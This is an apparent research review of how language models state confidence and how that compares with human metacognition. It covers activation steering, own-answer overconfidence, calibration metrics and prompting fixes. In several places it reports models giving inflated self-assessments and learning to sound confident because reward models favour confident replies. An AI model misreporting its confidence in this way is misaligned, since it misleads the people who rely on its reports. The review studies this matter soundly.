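In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed stated confidence by steering models' internal activity, mostly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Steering the activity there still raised or lowered the confidence Gemma then stated.

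The researchers also copied the activity at the line break from one question to another. When the copied activity came from a question Gemma had answered less confidently, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Blocking the model from attending to the question and answer when it produced the rating made little difference. Gemma therefore seems to assess an answer as soon as it has written it, and to retrieve that assessment when asked for a rating.

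Activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities explained only 10%, so the assessment is not just a copy of those probabilities. The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely held in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

This is good evidence that the model works out its confidence before it writes the number. The model could still be imitating people, because it would also have to work out how sure a person would sound about the answer, and could store that result in the same place. Calibration depends on whether the stored assessment tracks the correctness of the answer or something else.

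*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence largely reflects its commitment to an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then later decided whether to send the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. Its AUROC for predicting the later decision was usually higher, by as much as 0.26. Token probability predicted correctness and the decision about equally well in most cases.

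The difference alone doesn't settle the matter, because if a model simply declines whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict its decisions well even if it is a poor guide to the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. What remained still predicted the decision but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On this evidence, stated confidence does reflect something inside the model, but mainly how ready the model is to give an answer rather than decline.

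### Is there an overconfident part of the model?

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the attention heads behind confident errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. The researchers sorted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions by whether they were right and whether their token-probability confidence was at least 50%. For each group, they multiplied every head's output by an adjustable number and trained these numbers to find which heads the model needed to reproduce those answers.

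They then switched off a few heads, usually six to eight, chosen from those that supported confident errors and those that did not support confident right answers. On general exam questions, this gave slightly better calibration than temperature scaling, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 compared with 0.057 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain was larger on one set of medical questions, where Llama's ECE was 0.037 compared with 0.056. Accuracy stayed about the same.

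A control experiment suggests that Llama has no separate overconfident part, because the heads that support confident errors also seem to be needed for much of its ordinary processing. When the researchers switched off these heads as a group, accuracy fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy about as much. The researchers didn't measure stated confidence, though Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that found dedicated circuits for it, largely unconnected to whether the answer was correct.

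### Do certain words make a model surer?

Surface cues are features of the text that can affect confidence without changing the evidence. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) looks for these cues in the written reasoning of nine models. The researchers counted every sequence of one to five words and used regression to find which sequences go with high or low confidence in the final answer. They again measured confidence as token probability, because stated confidence had performed poorly in their early tests.

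Oddly, in a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" was associated with lower confidence. Such words may partly reflect the type of question. For example, "subtract", which appears mostly in arithmetic, was also associated with lower confidence.

To test whether the words have an effect, the researchers told each model to avoid the five sequences most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models. In the Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the better calibration came without a loss of performance. Telling models to use the same sequences should have made calibration worse, but ECE fell in five of the nine models. The instructions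 clearly changed how the models reasoned, but the experiment is weak evidence that these particular words make a model overconfident.

### Whose answer is it?

A chat program stores a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user or the assistant. Researchers can write any text under either label. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this to show models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the models how confident they were that it was right.

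The six open-weight models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap was 18 percentage points when models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". When the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and measured the token probability of "true", the gap was 16 points. The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" is roughly the largest of these three averages. The gap varied much more between individual models, from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B when they chose phrases. It also appeared on open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, where it was between 8 and 22 points.

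The result counts against the simplest version of the internal-signal account, because a pure estimate of correctness shouldn't depend on the label. It also isn't the sycophancy that many models show, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to. That would often be sensible in ordinary use, but in the multiple-choice test the researchers wrote each of the four options into the assistant's reply in turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it hadn't chosen.

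The fix is to ask about the answer as if it came from someone else. For the cart-page outage, an engineer would copy the assistant's diagnosis and the logs into a new conversation and ask how likely the stated cause is to be correct. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. In the multiple-choice test, presenting answers this way lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases.

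Those improvements probably overstate what the engineer would gain. Three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers a model's confidence will improve its calibration on this test. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording: one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". Even with the fix, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method, when it should have been 100%. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new figure distinguishes wrong answers from right ones any better.

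### What instruction tuning does

The same paper compares each model before and after instruction tuning. The ECE of the token probabilities averaged 0.06 before tuning, 0.19 after tuning, and 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points in total. The increase in ECE varied widely, with a rise from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B but to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

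A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Training on text scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so its expected score is

$$0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.6$. The model does best by reporting its real uncertainty. Now suppose that developers reward the model with one point for each right answer. Its expected reward is

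$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model should always answer A, which makes it more accurate but removes any sign of doubt from its token probabilities. In practice, developers usually limit how far this training can move a model, so the effect is less extreme.

Training an assistant on people's preferences can also make its stated confidence less reliable. The scores used in this training often come from a second program, called a reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Jixuan Leng and others, who found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not the replies are correct. An assistant trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

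Tuning is only part of the explanation. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option, ECE was about 0.39 before tuning and 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. (These figures aren't comparable with those for token probabilities, which have to add up to 100% across the four options.) So models trained only to predict text were already poor at stating their confidence as a number, as expected under the imitation account.

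### Two results that seem to conflict

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that four small open models were most confident when they were making things up. Their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, while guessing would give 0.5. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found almost the opposite, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5.

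Other results in this section fall between the two.

| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | Four open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Factual questions mixed with unanswerable ones | 0.28–0.36 |
| Kumaran | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B | Difficult multiple-choice questions | 0.51–0.68 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Trivia | 0.68–0.71 |
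| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.94–0.96 |

The questions explain part of the difference. Half of the 200 questions in Mason and Anand's main set have no answer, because they concern things such as invented people, fictional diseases or future events, so the right response is to decline. A model that says "I don't know" and then gives low confidence in that reply is right with low confidence, much like a model that answers "No, 5%" to a causal question.

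Counting refusals as correct could alone produce an AUROC in the reported range. Suppose a model answers 100 ordinary questions correctly with 90% confidence. Of 100 unanswerable questions, it declines 52 with 10% confidence and invents answers to the other 48 with 90% confidence. It is then right 76% of the time, which is about the average that Mason and Anand report. Its AUROC is 0.33, because the invented answers have the same confidence as the 100 correct answers and higher confidence than the 52 refusals. The model is therefore no more confident in its invented answers than in its correct ones, even though its AUROC is below 0.5. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper's main text doesn't specify how refusals were counted in the confidence test.

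The models matter too. Gemma 3 27B scored about 0.7 on questions from TriviaQA, the same collection that Meyer and colleagues used, so newer and stronger models may be better at this. Meyer and colleagues also checked every answer marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. Correcting those grades raises AUROC if the model was confident in the answers. But they didn't check the answers marked right, so they would have missed any that were wrong.

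The very high scores come from a small sample. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, 99 remained, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Claude eight. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake, with more confidence than it gave to any right answer, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86. Rewording the confidence question also moved between 4% and 9% of the ratings for the same answers across an 80% threshold.

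If Mason and Anand's figures come from their 200-question set, each model made around 48 errors, so a score as low as 0.36 is unlikely to be due to chance. But that result concerns small models and an unusual mix of questions. The 0.68 for Gemma is backed by a test on 2,000 ordinary trivia questions, so it is a better guide to what a mid-sized open model can do. The true figure for current frontier models may well be higher, but 17 errors are too few to show by how much.

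Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions. The proof applies to cases where the text looks the same either way and checking it would take too many resources. It leaves open whether stated confidence is informative in general, and the trivia results suggest that it often is.

### From trivia to causes

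Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions with short answers. It applies to causal explanations only if the model's internal assessment also correlates with being right about causes. On trivia, familiarity may be enough to judge an answer, because the answer that most often appears with a question is usually correct. A familiar cause can easily be the wrong one. For example, a rejected password is a common reason for a failed Wi-Fi connection, but a recording that stopped halfway did not justify concluding that it was the cause.

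The model would also have to assess a whole explanation. A trivia answer is a few words long, and Gemma seems to assess it at the line break that follows. An explanation of an outage makes several claims, some of which may be much more doubtful than others. In the reasoning model Magistral, information about confidence was spread through the text before the answer, and disrupting it at a single point had little effect. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave much more useful confidence ratings when it had to reason at length first, even on simple factual questions. Diagnosing a failure usually involves that kind of reasoning, which might make the model's stated confidence more useful.

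The findings are most likely to carry over to yes/no questions about whether one thing causes another, because these are the most similar to the questions in the experiments. Diagnoses are less similar, and many resemble Mason and Anand's unanswerable questions because the logs may not contain enough information to identify the cause.

Researchers could test this with an open model and a set of planted faults. They would find the direction in the model's activations that changes its stated confidence on trivia, then steer along it while the model rates its own diagnoses. If the ratings changed, the model would probably be using the same signal for both. They would also have to check whether the signal was stronger for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, since it could affect confidence in both tasks but track correctness only on trivia. Asking about each diagnosis twice, once as the model's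 own and once as an engineer's, would show whether the own-answer effect also occurs with diagnoses.

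## How does a model's self-report differ from human metacognition?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking, such as noticing a mistake before anyone points it out, feeling unsure or deciding to double-check. A language model that adds "90%" to its diagnosis appears to be monitoring itself too. Researchers have mostly compared people and models on trivia, predictions and exam questions, so the results bear only indirectly on causal explanations.

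### Measuring self-knowledge

Psychologists distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, their name for discrimination. They often measure sensitivity with AUROC, but *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points out that AUROC also depends on how good someone is at the task.

Suppose a cloud of dots drifts left or right across a screen, and a viewer has to say which. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, the dots produce a noisy signal in the viewer's brain. The signal averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, and the viewer answers "right" if the signal is above zero. Dividing the distance between the two averages by the standard deviation of the noise, σ, gives d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the viewer can tell the directions apart.

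The further the signal is from zero, the more likely the answer is to be right. But even if two viewers base their confidence perfectly on that distance, the one with the clearer signal gets the higher AUROC.

| Noise (σ) | d′ | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 0.66 |

A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that a perfect self-judge would need to produce the viewer's actual confidence ratings. Someone who is right 84% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.66 has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 0.5 here. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the decision, and a ratio above 1 means they also reflect information beyond that.

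*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports M-ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for models' stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for token-probability confidence. The two ranges come from different studies, the second of which covered only small models, so they aren't strictly comparable. In the first study, the models gave one of three numbers more than 75% of the time, and their M-ratios rose when the scale ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. A low M-ratio can therefore partly reflect how a model uses the confidence scale.

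### One signal or two?

The perfect self-judge uses one signal for both the answer and the confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call this a first-order account. (O'Neill and colleagues' theory of confidence in causal ratings is another example.) If the dots are equally likely to move either way, the chance that the answer is right is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}},$$

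where $X$ is the signal. With σ at 1 and a signal of 0.2, the viewer answers "right" with 60% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have changed the answer. A first-order account therefore can't explain how people realise that they have just made a mistake.

One solution is to let more evidence arrive after the answer. If the viewer's next glimpse of the dots gives a signal of −0.8, the two signals add up to −0.6, and confidence in "right" drops to 23%.

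In a second-order account, a separate process judges the viewer's answer. It combines that answer with its own noisy signal about the dots and an estimate of how reliable this signal and the one behind the answer are. Fleming and Daw show that this is the same calculation as judging someone else's answer. The answer itself counts as evidence. If the second signal is exactly zero and its noise is unrelated to the noise in the first, it doesn't indicate the direction, but a viewer who is right 84% of the time should still be 84% confident.

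A second-order account can also explain why people's accuracy on a task doesn't always match their ability to judge that accuracy. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain do well above chance on visual tasks but have little idea how well they are doing. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes a milder case, an experiment in which some features of an image affected people's accuracy and different features affected how well they judged that accuracy.

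Steyvers and Peters suggest that a language model may not evaluate its own answers separately unless its design or the prompt calls for it. But in experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Gemma seemed to assess its answers before reaching the request for a rating, which is some evidence against this. A second-order account would also explain why models are more confident in answers labelled as their own.

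Patterns of confidence alone may not be enough to tell how a language model arrives at its confidence. When people judge which way dots are moving, clearer motion typically makes them more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. Fleming and Daw found that the first-order account, the version with later evidence and the second-order account all predict this pattern, so finding it in a language model would not show which account applies.

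### Hard questions and easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in language models. Their 11 models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions.

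Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. For a guess $g$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

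where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it.

In the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. In the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by only 46 percentage points between the two, while the true chance rose by 82.

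Michael and colleagues explain models' overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones as regression to the mean, which happens whenever confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a model's accuracy on three tests is 55%, 75% and 95%, and its confidence changes half as much, from 65% to 75% to 85%. Its confidence is right on average, but 10 points too high on the hardest test and 10 points too low on the easiest. A person or a simple statistical program with the same loose link would show the same effect, so the pattern doesn't require any human-like bias.

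Average overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions. In the extreme case, a model that gives nearly the same confidence every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with its Wi-Fi diagnoses, will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones.

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, than in the six ordinary chat models.

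| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true chance | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

For Claude 3 Haiku, the last figure was 10 points, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The older chat models therefore resemble people most. The reasoning models' advantage may not extend to diagnosing a failed server, because a model can work out life expectancy step by step and may have seen the life tables in training. The study had no human participants, so the comparison with people relies on earlier research.

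### Looking back on a task

After a quiz, people have some idea of how it went, because some answers came easily and others were guesses. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested whether people and chatbots use this experience. In three of their five studies, participants estimated their score once after a short practice round with feedback, and again after the main round without feedback.

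One task was to recognise 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary. Another had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. The third had 30 similar questions about life at an unnamed university, such as which sports team had better grades. Between 110 and 164 people did each task, and each model did it 30 or 100 times.

| Task | Participant | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
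|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
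| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

People's average estimate fell in all three tasks. The models' estimates rose in eight of ten cases, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate from 10 to 14. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer told Bittel that AI "appears not to engage in introspection, at least not skillfully".

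The models may have had little new information to use. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, so a model that was 72% sure of each of the 20 sketches could estimate a score of 14.4 just by adding up those ratings. If each rating was too high, the estimated score would also be too high.

People's lower estimates after a task weren't always more accurate. Cash and colleagues measured how far each participant's estimate was from their own score. For people, this average error fell clearly only in the sketching task, from 2.95 to 2.36. It fell from 4.84 to 4.28 on the university questions, which could be chance, and rose slightly on the trivia, where the average person ended up expecting to get 9.7 out of 22, when guessing would get 11. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell in both of its tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on the trivia by raising an estimate that had been too low.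 The results fit a general tendency for people to become less sure after doing a task, which makes their estimates more accurate if they were overconfident before it.

People and ChatGPT-4o also differ in the direction of their errors. Before the main trivia round, people's average estimate was almost exactly right, but the typical person was off by 3.5 questions. ChatGPT-4o was off by about as much, but it nearly always guessed too high. Averaging many people's estimates would cancel most of their errors, but asking ChatGPT again would mostly give the same overestimate.

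Across the five studies, the models did no worse than people overall. Their estimates of their scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in seven. Their AUROC was at least as good as people's in 24 of 28 comparisons, but Steyvers and Peters note that these didn't correct for accuracy. On the trivia questions, AUROC was 0.50 for people and 0.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People got only 52% of those questions right, and under the signal detection model, even perfect metacognition at that accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.52. Sonnet got 73% right, for which the limit is about 0.70. The difference in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet has better metacognition.

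### Knowing oneself or knowing the question

A model could seem to know its own limits just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two models both predict that they will get the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong. Each then gets 60 of the 70 right and 5 of the 30. Their predictions are useful, but each model's predictions would be just as accurate for the other model.

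Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge beyond this. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model predicted, yes or no, whether it could solve it, usually without some helpful extra information. The researchers then checked whether it could.

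The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. When two models disagreed, it was mostly because one said yes more readily to every question. In one set of general-knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence.

Moran and Whiting then measured pairwise calibration, which tests whether, of two models, the one with higher stated confidence does better on a question. The score is a rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It averaged only 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on very hard mathematics problems.

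Even these small scores may not reflect self-knowledge, because they can come from differences in overall ability. If one model refuses every question and always predicts failure, its partner will appear to have self-knowledge, since the partner's yes answers will coincide with better performance. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared in every set but one.

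The exception was a set of easier mathematics problems, where the average score was 0.072. The effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model, which had a median score of 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without using it. The distinction matters less to a user, who may be better served by confidence based on a real attempt.

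In all seven combinations of model and question set examined, the average prediction of all the models also forecast a model's success about as well as the model's own repeated predictions, or better. For GPT-4o on the easier mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.742 for the group's predictions and 0.630 for GPT-4o's own. If this carries over to diagnosis, an engineer who sends an outage to the most confident assistant may just be choosing the one that is most confident about everything.

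Moran and Whiting chose yes/no answers because models from different companies use percentages differently. But these answers could miss finer self-knowledge, because a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure would both answer yes. Their results suggest that some information was lost. On three of the six sets, a simple statistical program that looked for words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in a model's reasoning predicted success better than the model's yes/no answers. On the legal questions, the program's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.474 for Gemini Flash's own answers. Some of the program's predictive power came from the questions rather than the model's reasoning, since a version given only the question scored 0.662.

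Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gives another reason not to extend the yes/no results to percentages. Twenty models took two tests. In one they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and in the other they gave a confidence from 0 to 100. How well a model separated right from wrong answers on one test did not correlate with how well it did so on the other. The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain the lack of correlation.

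Moran and Whiting also asked mainly about ability before an attempt, whereas an assistant that states 90% confidence in a diagnosis is rating an answer it has already given. They did not test people, so it is unclear how much private self-knowledge people would have shown. In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, people judge themselves much as they would judge someone else. But Steyvers and Peters think that people have privileged access to at least some of their own thinking, and that models are worse than people at keeping their own beliefs separate from a speaker's. Binder and colleagues found that a trained model predicted its own answers better than another model could, which suggests that models can have some private knowledge too.

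### Explaining how a zipper works

People are especially prone to overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used to show this in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

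People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain how something works. This illusion of explanatory depth was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. People may therefore be more overconfident in their causal explanations than their confidence in trivia suggests, and the same could be true of models.

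One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the possibility that people also feel they already know what they could easily find out from a search engine or an AI.

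It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a language model, and existing results suggest different outcomes. In Cash and colleagues' studies, models mostly raised their estimates after the tasks, so explaining a mechanism might make them more confident. But Podolak and Verma found that a model's confidence ratings became more useful when it reasoned at length first. People may discover gaps in their knowledge when they can't think of the next step, whereas a model can keep writing fluently past such a gap, as many models did in Tran and colleagues' study when they restated the symptoms of an outage as its cause.

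A version of the experiment for models should replace the 1-to-7 rating with a question whose answer can be checked, such as "How likely is it that an expert would find no serious error in your explanation?" The model would answer before and after writing the explanation, and experts would grade the explanation. Without the grades, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in confidence was a correction or an overreaction like people's on the trivia questions. In some conversations, researchers should give the model an unrelated writing task between the two answers, to check whether being asked twice changes the answer by itself. Including factual questions would show whether any overconfidence is greater for explanations of mechanisms, as it is in people.

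### Do newer models know themselves better?

Much of this evidence is old. Michael and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, and Cash and colleagues studied models from 2023 to early 2025. Moran and Whiting also studied some newer models, but none of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra, which did best on Leban and colleagues' causal questions. The developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed don't fill this gap.

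Cacioli tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. AUROC, which measures discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones), ranged from 0.498 for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.792 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.765, but GPT-5.4 scored only 0.649, so recent models don't always discriminate well. These figures don't measure calibration, and they aren't corrected for accuracy.

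AUROC can rise because a model now gives lower confidence to its wrong answers, or because it no longer makes the mistakes it used to make with high confidence. Cacioli separated these two causes by looking at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Errors the newer model corrected | Change in confidence on the remaining errors |
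|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |

Gemma 4 mostly gave more correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 had lower confidence in the errors it still made. The questions were chosen because the older model had high confidence on them, so some fall in confidence is likely in any such comparison. But the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed no fall, so the change from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 was probably a real improvement in self-monitoring.

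The models' confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects (average AUROC 0.750) and least informative on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic (0.655). Many scientific questions are about causes, but this test didn't score causal questions separately.

Liu and colleagues describe models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate, and say that researchers don't yet understand how further training affects it. Steyvers and Peters see the response to training as one of the clearer differences between models and people. Feedback can improve people's calibration, but there is no evidence that it improves their discrimination, whereas training can improve both in a language model. The model's gains partly carried over to new subject areas, but not to a different kind of self-judgement, such as choosing which of two questions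 it was more likely to have answered correctly.

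## What brings stated confidence closer to accuracy?

Agreement scores, temperature scaling and labels computed from the evidence adjust or replace the confidence figure an assistant states. Researchers have also tried to get the model to state a more accurate figure, by asking for it differently or by training the model. A third approach changes the wording of the explanation, because an accurate figure helps little if readers trust fluent text more than the number beside it. The experiments mostly use exam questions, trivia and mathematics, so they provide only indirect evidence about causal explanations.

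### Asking before the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suspected that producing an answer makes a model overconfident in it. They gave three models science questions in batches of ten, using one prompt to ask only how many the model could answer correctly and a separate prompt to ask for the answers. They compared this method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, with several ordinary ways of asking. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over nine sets of questions.

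| Model | Answer and confidence together | Several guesses, each with a probability | Ten answers, then an estimated score | Estimated score only, answers separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages come from the paper's individual results because its column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The paper reports a 58% reduction in ECE for GPT-4o, but that figure is Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

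The last two columns are the fairest comparison because both methods produce one estimate for ten questions. Separating the estimate from the answers helped all three models, especially Claude. But part of the gain comes from lower confidence in general, which improves calibration on hard questions and worsens it on easy ones. On expert-level chemistry, Claude's ECE fell from 0.518 to 0.217. On college biology, where it got almost 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.171.

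The method also worked on short factual questions without answer options. On 100 hard ones, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, while its accuracy was 31% with the ordinary prompt and 36% with the new one. The gap between average confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 0.56 to 0.11. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for the new method, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than that gap.

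Asking an assistant how many of ten outages it can diagnose tells an engineer roughly how far to trust it overall, but not which diagnoses to check. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, suits diagnosis better because it works on one incident at a time and makes the model consider other possible causes. This method halved Claude's expected calibration error but barely helped GPT-4o.

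Xu and colleagues also had the models play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The "experts" predicted much higher scores than the "laymen", but accuracy hardly changed. An instruction such as "you are an expert engineer" could therefore make an assistant sound surer without improving its diagnoses.

### Reasoning for longer, then looking for mistakes

Extra reasoning can lead a model to the right answer, but it can also produce a more convincing argument for a wrong one. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose too.

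The paper's summary nevertheless reports that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. The best evidence for this comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Between the lowest and highest effort, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This shows that longer reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, but it leaves out the questions where extra reasoning corrected a wrong answer and higher confidence was deserved.

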